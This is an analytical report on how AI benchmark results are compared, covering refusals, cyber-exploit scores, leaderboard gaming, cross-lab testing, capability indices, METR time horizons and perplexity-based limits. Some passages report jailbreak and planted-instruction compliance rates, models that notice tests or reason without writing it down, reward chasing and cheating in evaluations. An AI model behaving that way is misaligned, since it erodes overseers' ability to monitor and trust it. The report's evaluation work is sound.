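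As with other refusals, a buyer of Fable needs a score that includes the blocked requests, while someone assessing how dangerous the underlying model is needs the Mythos score. Leaving out the blocked tasks suits neither purpose well, though it may do little harm if there are few of them.

Results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, show how to check whether missing tasks could have changed a ranking. OpenAI announced in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks at the xhigh effort setting, while Fable's covered 113 at its maximum setting. If Fable averaged F% on those 113 tasks and would have earned full marks on the other nine, including them would raise its average by (100 − F) × 9/122 points.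 That could close the 5.5-point gap only if F were below about 25%. The missing tasks almost certainly didn't decide the order, since even the older Opus 5 had scored 55.5% in September.

The difference in score might be due to chance. The standard error of a pass-or-fail score on 122 tasks is about 4.4 points in this range, though it is probably somewhat smaller here because this test awards partial credit. The difference in cost is much too large to be due to chance, but some of it may come from running Fable at its most expensive setting.

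### A shared benchmark: Terminal-Bench-Science

Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a project led by researchers at Stanford University, tests an agent on 70 tasks drawn from scientists' own research. Anthropic and OpenAI both used it to promote their November models, eight days apart. The Anthropic figures below come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, and OpenAI's November claim comes from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

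| | Anthropic, 9 November | OpenAI, 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Who can use it | Mainly vetted organisations | Users of ChatGPT Work, Codex and the programming interface |
| Result | 74.6% | 9 points above GPT-6 Astra |
| Score for the older GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% | 64.6%, in OpenAI's September table |
| Claim | Ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | A new high |

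Which of the two new models ranks higher depends on which GPT-6 Astra score is the starting point. Adding 9 points to OpenAI's own 64.6% gives 73.6%, one point below Mythos 5.2. Adding them to the 68.1% in Anthropic's comparison gives 77.1%, 2.5 points above it.

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science probably come from separate runs. Anthropic's 68.1% matches 143 successes in 210 attempts, or three attempts at each of the 70 tasks. Every score on the benchmark's launch leaderboard also matches a whole number of successes out of 210. OpenAI's 64.6% does not, but it does match 226 successes in 350 attempts, or five per task. Anthropic may therefore have taken its figure from the leaderboard, while OpenAI ran its own test. OpenAI's table reports the best result at any effort setting, which ought to favour Astra, yet its score is lower. The harness or chance could explain this.

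Neither ranking of the new models is reliable. With 70 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 75% has a standard error of 5.2 points. Repeated attempts would reduce that somewhat, but not enough to make a lead of 1 or 2.5 points convincing. Scores have clearly risen since the benchmark's release, when the best model on the leaderboard, Opus 5, scored 30.0%. Astra's September lead over Fable 5.1, at 64.6% to 52.6%, is probably also real, because it is about twice the standard error.

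That leaderboard compares combinations of model and harness. Its operators ran OpenAI's models in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, which are those companies' own tools. They also ran two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, in Claude Code, so the scores of 8.1% and 7.1% may understate what those models can do.

### A dangerous-capability test: ExploitGym

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI reports 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* gives Anthropic's result for Mythos 5.2 as 341 of 869 tasks, or 39.2%, and notes that not all the tasks are solvable.

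| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra, without production safeguards | Mythos 5.2, the version with looser safeguards |
| Score | 42.4% | 39.2% |
| Company's rating of the cyber risk | Critical | Below Tier 2 |
| What that level means | With the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance | Can conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously, with new offensive methods and the ability to adapt and persist |

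OpenAI removed the benchmark's six-hour time limit for its own models. It says they are fast enough for this to have little effect, but it gives no score with the limit in place. The two companies may also have calculated their scores differently. No whole number of successes out of 869 rounds to 42.4%, so OpenAI probably averaged several attempts or used a slightly different set of tasks.

With 869 tasks, the standard error is about 1.7 points. The 3.2-point gap is a little under two standard errors even before allowing for the time limit, so it isn't enough to establish that Astra is the better attacker. The comparison OpenAI published in September is much more reliable because Astra led Mythos 5.1 by 12 points, and only a very large effect of the time limit could overturn that result. A related test, ExploitBench, can't show which model is better because Astra scored 100% and Mythos 5.2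 scored close to that.

These similar scores came with very different risk ratings. OpenAI's Critical level concerns finding flaws and building attacks, whereas Anthropic's Tier 2 requires a model to run a whole operation alone. A model could meet the first without meeting the second, so a regulator should not use the two labels to rank models by danger. Besides benchmark scores, OpenAI had experts' findings that Astra could use unknown vulnerabilities to break into hardened browsers. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed its rating. Without knowing that, an outsider cannot work out how Anthropic would have rated Astra.

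### Private testing on a public leaderboard

A public leaderboard run by someone else should take some of these choices away from developers. Chatbot Arena has been among the most popular. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes it, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the more helpful one. The site converts many such votes into ratings. On the usual scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

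P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. The study analysed about 2 million votes and counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. Withholding the weaker scores violates the rating method's assumption that published results are a fair sample. In the study's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

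If the scores of ten versions follow a bell curve, the highest will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points from publishing only the best implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. Part of that spread is luck in the voting. If all ten versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, publishing only the highest score would add about 15 points by luck alone. Any further gain requires real differences between the versions. The study also submitted models to the live site and found that a developer could gain an advantage even by submitting identical ones.

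The site's operator replied that the simulation was flawed because it treated real differences in quality as noise. It also said that any developer could test models before release, and that users' fresh votes determined the published score. The reply is partly right, since new votes gradually remove the effect of luck, and if users prefer the version a company selects, its high rating is accurate. But a company that tries 27 versions learns far more about what Arena voters like than one that tries a single version, so its rating may rise without any improvement on other work. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* raises a similar concern, that models can overfit to the formats and topics popular on the site.

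Access to the voting data was unequal too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. The data include users' prompts, which are useful for training a model to do well on the site.

Llama 4 shows how misleading the choice of version can be. In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place rating for Llama 4 Maverick, but the rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one it released to the public. When the leaderboard's operator added the released version, it ranked 32nd. The operator said that Meta should have been clearer about the customised model, and it changed its rules. New votes could not have corrected the error, because people were voting on a model they could not download.

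### When laboratories and governments test each other's models

One way to avoid the choices companies make in their launch tables is to have someone else run the same tests on every company's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, after both had relaxed some of the safeguards that would have interfered. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

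OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions when tested without web access, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. How models rank on such a test depends on the scoring rule, because guessing increases both correct answers and errors. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as the Claude models or better overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse.

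Competitors have good reason to look hard for faults in each other's models, so when a company reports results unflattering to its own models, as Anthropic did after testing OpenAI's o3, those results are fairly credible. The weakness of the exercise was that each company had developed its tests on its own models and knew best how to run those models. Neither company presented the results as an exact ranking.

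Governments have gone further in agreeing on a common procedure. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) dates the network's founding to November 2024. That month, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages.

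In a second exercise, led by Singapore, members tested two models with downloadable weights in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Both people and a language model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied between languages, but so did the reliability of the language-model grader. A difference in results between two languages could therefore come from the model, the translation or the grader. The members concluded that such tests need translations adapted to the local culture, clearer instructions for human graders and more thorough checks of the prompt given to the language-model grader.

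The third exercise, in 2025, covered agents. Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the cybersecurity tests. The institutes focused more on how to run the tests than on which model did best. That was probably the right priority, since a common ranking means little until the testers can explain why their results differ.

CAISI has published comparisons under its own name, including one in September 2025 that tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed.

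Gaps of that size are far too large to be chance, but they depend on what CAISI chose to compare. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloadable weights on its own servers. This is the right test for a company that plans to do the same, but it is less suited to predicting how DeepSeek's own service, with its filters, would behave. CAISI also compared DeepSeek only with American models, so the results cannot show whether the weakness is specific to Chinese developers or common among models from elsewhere.

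CAISI's commitment to US interests adds to the doubt. The US commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. NIST states that CAISI's work in the Network is meant to "counter authoritarian influence" and that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". This is a good reason for an institute in another country to repeat the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat them because the DeepSeek weights are public.

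Private testers have less of a stake in which model wins, but they also have to decide what to measure. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and trading, although they considered it bad at software engineering. They deliberately left out government and real estate to focus on the fields where leading models are most valuable, so an estate agent could reasonably want a different test. Epoch AI instead tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its own capabilities index. The two results are compatible, since the best model available may still not be good enough for a particular job.

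### What agreement could change

Developers could remove many of these differences with little extra work. They could agree on the number of attempts, the time limit and the effort settings for each shared benchmark, and run it once under those rules before adding a result in their preferred setup. For ExploitGym, this would mean one more run of Astra with the six-hour limit. They could also agree on how to handle blocked requests, for example by counting blocked tasks as failures and publishing the number of blocked tasks beside the score. The Network's written guidance and OpenAI's playbook already suggest similar steps.

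Selective reporting is harder to stop because companies benefit from it. A company that publishes a benchmark on which its rivals did better helps those rivals, and an agreement on methods would not oblige it to publish anything. One partial remedy is for companies to name their benchmarks before they have any results, so that readers notice if one is missing. Leaderboard operators can similarly reveal the extent of private testing by publishing how many versions each company tried.

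Confidentiality also creates differences between laboratories and testers, and some of it is justified. Secret test questions are less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders can't check them for errors. Companies shouldn't give a version of their model without safeguards to everyone who wants to check a hacking score. They also keep their prompts and harnesses private to protect their products.

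A trusted outside institute can avoid part of this problem by testing several companies' models under confidential terms. The UK AI Security Institute is well placed to do so because it tested both GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.2 before release. It could run one cyber test on both companies' newest models with the same harness, time limit and grader, and publish the scores without releasing the questions. Each developer would still control which version of its model the institute received. Mowshowitz reports that METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

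## Comparing results across benchmarks and over time

A percentage score depends on how hard the questions are, so a model that scores 70% on one test isn't necessarily better than a model that scores 40% on a different test, even if both tests were run correctly. In OpenAI's September table, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Scores also depend on the answer format. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70% on a test with four options per question, but would score 60% if the answers were free-form.

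Comparing results over time is also hard because testers keep replacing old benchmarks with harder ones. To make results comparable, testers have tried averaging scores across many benchmarks, estimating each benchmark's difficulty with a statistical model, and measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people.

### Weighted averages

The simplest way to combine tests is to average them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Within coding, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15% of the whole index and Terminal-Bench 4.0 for 10%.

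Equal weights for the four categories are a choice, and another choice can put a different model first. The two models below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 60 | 50 |
| Coding | 50 | 70 |
| Science | 40 | 30 |
| General | 50 | 46 |
| **Index with 25% for each category** | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| **Index with 40% for coding and 20% for each of the others** | 50.0 | 53.2 |

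A law firm and a software company could each be right to prefer a different row. Both would do better to look at the category scores than at either index.

The printed weights can also misrepresent how much each test affects the index. If models range from 20 to 70 on a test with a 10% weight, that test can separate them by 5 index points. A test with a 15% weight on which every model scores between 88 and 92 can separate them by only 0.6. A test therefore loses influence as it saturates, even if its weight stays the same. One of the nine tests, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating like those on Chatbot Arena, and Artificial Analysis has to convert it to the other tests' scale before averaging. A conversion that spreads the ratings further apart has the same effect as a larger weight.

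Some weights also reflect value judgments. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, contributes 10% for correct answers and 5% for avoiding made-up ones. Reversing the two weights would favour models that more often give no answer instead of a made-up one.

### Item response models

Educational testers faced this problem long ago, since pupils who sit different exams still need comparable marks. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

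P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. NIST's simplest model, with its log-odds for models and items, is the special case in which a is 1 for every item.

For a model with θ = 1 and an easy item with a = 1 and b = −1, the exponent is −2 and P is 0.88. On a hard item with a = 1 and b = 2, the exponent is +1 and P is 0.27. If the hard item had a = 2, P would fall to 0.12, because a steeper curve gives a lower P when θ is the same distance below b.

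Turning the formula around gives the ability that corresponds to a score:

θ = b + ln(P/(1 − P))/a

Suppose every question on the first test has difficulty b = −1 and every question on the second has b = 2, with discrimination a = 1 on both. A model that scores 70% on the first test then has an ability of −0.15, while a model that scores 40% on the second has an ability of 1.59 and is the better model despite its lower percentage.

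This calculation requires values for a and b, which come from models with scores on both tests. If the same five models all score much lower on the second test, the second test is harder. Two tests with no models in common can still be linked through a third test that shares models with each.

Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, treating the benchmark much as an exam board would treat one question. The data fix only the relative positions, since adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore had to choose the scale. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium effort) at 150, according to *Introducing the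 Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

The result for a new model can be quite uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, probably because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the upper end of the model's ability.

ECI assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. This works fairly well when strong models are better at nearly everything, but badly for models with uneven skills. In tests by Kan and colleagues, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did poorly at software engineering. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead gives each model a score for each of four skills and estimates how much each skill counts on each benchmark. This method can describe specialized models, but it needs more data and produces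 a single ranking only if someone decides how to weight the skills.

The method also assumes that published scores are comparable, although changing the harness can move a score by 10 points or more. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* lists better infrastructure for like-for-like scores as remaining work. And the method needs enough results to link the benchmarks. Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch AI's index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, but too few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones for its scores to be directly comparable with the public index.

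Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. This comparison is only meaningful if 10 points represent the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark data can establish which model is better but not by how much. The spacing of ECI scores comes from an assumed logistic curve, and a differently shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others. Growth in METR's time horizons, which use a different unit, also sped up in 2024, by 40% according to Epoch AI, compared with 90% for ECI. Because both measures accelerated, it is more likely that progress did speed up, but the size of the change evidently depends on the scale.

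### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizons express ability in hours of expert work, a unit that a layperson can understand. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR takes tasks from three collections, ranging from software chores that take seconds to research engineering that takes hours, and times skilled people on them. Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, usually with METR's own harness. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

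With t for the human time and h for the horizon, the curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The slope β determines how sharply the success rate falls each time the task doubles in length. For a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and β = 0.7, the predicted success rate is 80% on a one-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore about one hour. With β = 1.4, the 50% horizon would still be 4 hours, but the 80% horizon would be about two. A 4-hour horizon does not mean the model can reliably do anything a person could do in 4 hours.

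METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions, and some are much wider. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* complains about an interval that runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR has few long tasks and regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. This affects the newest models, whose estimates fall in that range.

With so little data on long tasks, the analyst's choices matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, while older models changed less. Occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the logistic curve substantially, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. According to 4o4-ai's summary of the same note, other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizons of recent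 models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public makes little difference for most models but cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Decisions about how to treat cheating add to these effects, and alone halved the estimate for GPT-5.4.

The long-run trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee, speaking personally, points out that many different curves fit the data reasonably well and still give horizons that grow exponentially. An error that inflates every model's horizon by a fifth doesn't change the growth rate. But METR had to make a correction that affected recent models most, which did change the growth rate.

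In January 2026, METR changed both the tasks and the software behind its AI time horizon estimates. According to PulseAugur's *METR updates AI time horizon estimates with new tasks and infrastructure*, version 1.1 has 34% more tasks, including more long ones. METR also replaced Vivaria, its 2023 system for running tests, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Others can now rerun tests in the same framework more easily.

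METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Some of the others were no longer available, and some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have required major changes to the harness. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. This is reassuring but not a strict test, because an interval from half to double the estimate would also contain a fairly large shift. METR changed the tasks and the software at the same time, so a shift in one model's horizon is hard to attribute to either change. A trend line from GPT-2 to the present has to combine the old and new series, and only the 14 models with both estimates can be used to check how well the two series agree.

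### Saturated, revised and replaced tests

MMLU, the exam benchmark, shows how an ordinary test becomes less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI lists scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model is unlikely to score much above 93% unless it has seen the faulty answer key.

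These scores nearly level off after 2023 because the test had few hard questions left, not because progress had nearly stopped. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, the distance to the 93% ceiling fell from 4.3 points to 2.8, so about a third of the remaining solvable questions went from wrong to right. In an item response model with discrimination a = 1, an item's contribution to precision is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of answering correctly. This is 0.25 for an item the model gets right half the time and 0.02 for one it gets right 98% of the time. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks by plotting measurement error against ability. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks whose scores rise steeply with ability saturate quickly, while those with shallower curves can separate models over a wider range.

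Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, was a clear measure of the leading models for less than two years. The best model scored 8% when the benchmark's paper appeared in January 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created HLE, have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis uses HLE-Diamond in place of HLE in its current index, and measured a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on it in October.

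The 68% should not be plotted on the same line as the older HLE scores. If 10% of the questions in an exam have wrong answer keys, a model that gets half of the sound questions right and none of the faulty ones scores 45%. Once the faulty questions are removed, it scores 50% without having improved. If the editors also remove easy questions, its score may fall instead. The usual remedy is to run several models on both versions and use their pairs of scores to convert one scale to the other.

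The Intelligence Index has changed in this way several times. The version 3.0 scores below come from Aigazine's *AI model index shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 leading*. The version 4.0 scores come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a report on that version's launch, and from lmlearning's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), an end-of-May copy of the leaderboard. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the version 4.1 scores in June.

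| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 51 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 61 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | | 60 | 55 |
| Kimi K2.6 | | 54 | 43 |

Subtracting 5 from a version 4.0 score gives a reasonable estimate of the version 4.1 score for the two leaders, but not for Kimi K2.6, which lost 11 points. On a straight line through the scores of Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6, a difference of one point on version 4.0 corresponds to about 1.9 points on version 4.1. The line predicts a version 4.1 score of 54 for GPT-5.5, which scored 55. With only three models, this conversion is rough, and it may be badly wrong for scores well below Kimi's.

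No formula that keeps models in the same order can convert index scores from version 3.0 to version 4.0, because Gemini 3 Pro was 3 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on the old version and 1 point behind on the new one. Version 4.0 replaced three tests that the leading models had nearly mastered, so it measures a somewhat different mixture of skills.

Scores can rise even when the list of tests stays the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated some tests and corrected grading errors in one of them. Scores went up slightly, and the ranking of the models was mostly unchanged.

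An index operator can keep scores comparable over time by rerunning a fixed group of older models on every new version of the index. Companies make this harder by withdrawing old models from service, as METR found. Models with downloadable weights suit this purpose better because testers can keep their own copies. However, they are usually weaker than the leading models, so they link the versions at the lower end of the scale, where the link matters least.

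### Rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt, a machine-learning researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that the ranking of models usually carries over from one dataset to another, but that scores rarely do, even when the datasets are similar. He thinks people expect the wrong thing from benchmarks, which contribute to science mainly by ranking models.

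His evidence comes largely from image recognition. Models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on many other image datasets. For a harder test, researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy material collected on the web, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. They then trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

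*ImageNot* is strong evidence about model designs because every design was trained on the same data. Today's language models differ in training data as well as design, and a developer can raise its model's rank on one benchmark by training on similar tasks. The ImageNet-era designs also span years of large improvements, so the gaps between them are easier to reproduce than the 1 or 2 points that often separate today's leading models.

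*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) found, less reassuringly, that a different choice of tasks could substantially change how methods compare, so a method may look superior because of the tasks its inventors happened to use. The two positions are compatible. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 kept their order between index versions, with Kimi well behind in both, while Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, which were a few points apart, changed places. A large lead on several unrelated tests will probably hold on the next one.

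A regulator also can't judge danger from a ranking, since even the lowest-ranked model may already be dangerous.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that involves no tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that language models get most of their intelligence from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. If so, a good measure of prediction would track general ability, and no one would have to choose benchmarks.

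Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester gives the model a text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability given to token i. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30. Their average is 1.46 and the perplexity is 4.3, so the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety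 Limits*. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token thus rose from 37% to more than 45%.

A model's average loss per token depends on how its tokenizer cuts up the text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 250. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer ones, the first model's loss is 1.0 and the second's is 1.25. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, warns against comparisons across vocabularies for this reason. OpenAI moved to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the change. If it doesn't, longer tokens would make the newer models look worse than they are. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens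 removes most of the problem.

The choice of text matters too. OpenAI measured its models on a fairly small amount of unseen computer code. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models train on more code, so they may have improved more on code than on other text. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), got similar results with code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture. He studied only models with downloadable weights, so his finding may not apply to OpenAI's.

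Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone. He named no first limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that the first milestone should concern how well people can monitor the models. As reproduced in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, his post concedes four weaknesses:

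- Companies use different texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some of any text is unpredictable.

A change in error is hard to interpret without knowing the lowest achievable error. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 removes half of the avoidable error if that minimum is 0.7, but only a sixth if it is 0.3.

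Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but considered it a poor basis for a limit. His main evidence is a comparison of loss with Anthropic's internal version of ECI. The figures for OpenAI's models appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

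| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models likewise rose from 130 to 140 on the index with nearly the same loss. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. This is consistent with OpenAI's own chart, which Mowshowitz reads as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

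Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the figure through the training mix or the format of the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* supports this with figures from Anthropic, whose larger pretrained models scored lower for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan grants that larger models are also better at noticing tests, which makes those scores harder to trust. He also grants that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which supports OpenAI's worry about monitoring.

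The two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest, since OpenAI and Kaplan would both combine several measures. OpenAI wants perplexity "alongside other evaluations", while Kaplan favours capability benchmarks run after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up AI research.

Ivanov estimated how much AI progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He fitted a line predicting ECI from perplexity and release date for 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best such models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a cap (95% interval 35% to 75%). The true share could be higher, because companies would probably put more effort into the later stages of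 training if a cap blocked progress in the first.

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss with their own code and text, so for now readers can compare only how steeply the two companies' loss curves fall. To compare the levels of loss, someone would have to run both companies' pretrained models on the same recent, unpublished text and divide the loss by the number of characters. Neither company gives outsiders access to those models, and customers use versions that have been trained further.

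## How results are used to make decisions

A developer that accepts a limit on perplexity or any other score needs a rule for deciding when a model has reached it. The decision is easy unless the score is close to the limit, in which case the size of the test and the consequences of a mistake matter as much as the score.

### A score close to the limit

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of a certain kind of dangerous task. A new model solves 44 of 100 such tasks, which is below the limit, but the score may be low by chance. The standard error is 5.0 points, and a score falls more than 1.645 standard errors below the model's real accuracy only about 5% of the time. Adding that margin to 44% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 52%. Because this is above 50%, the developer has not ruled out that the model has reached the limit, though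 the test doesn't show that it has.

If the model solves 176 of 400 tasks, the score is still 44%, but the upper bound falls to 48%, so chance is now an unlikely explanation for a score below the limit. The test may still understate the model's ability. If a poor harness and a few refusals lowered the score by 8 points, the model's real accuracy is about 52% and the developer's conclusion is wrong. Correcting for even a 2-point loss would raise the upper bound to 50%. Such losses could easily happen, since changing the harness alone has moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points, and adding more tasks would not help. To allow for both chance and an 8-point loss, a developer should require a score of about 38% or less on the 400 tasks.

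### What each mistake costs

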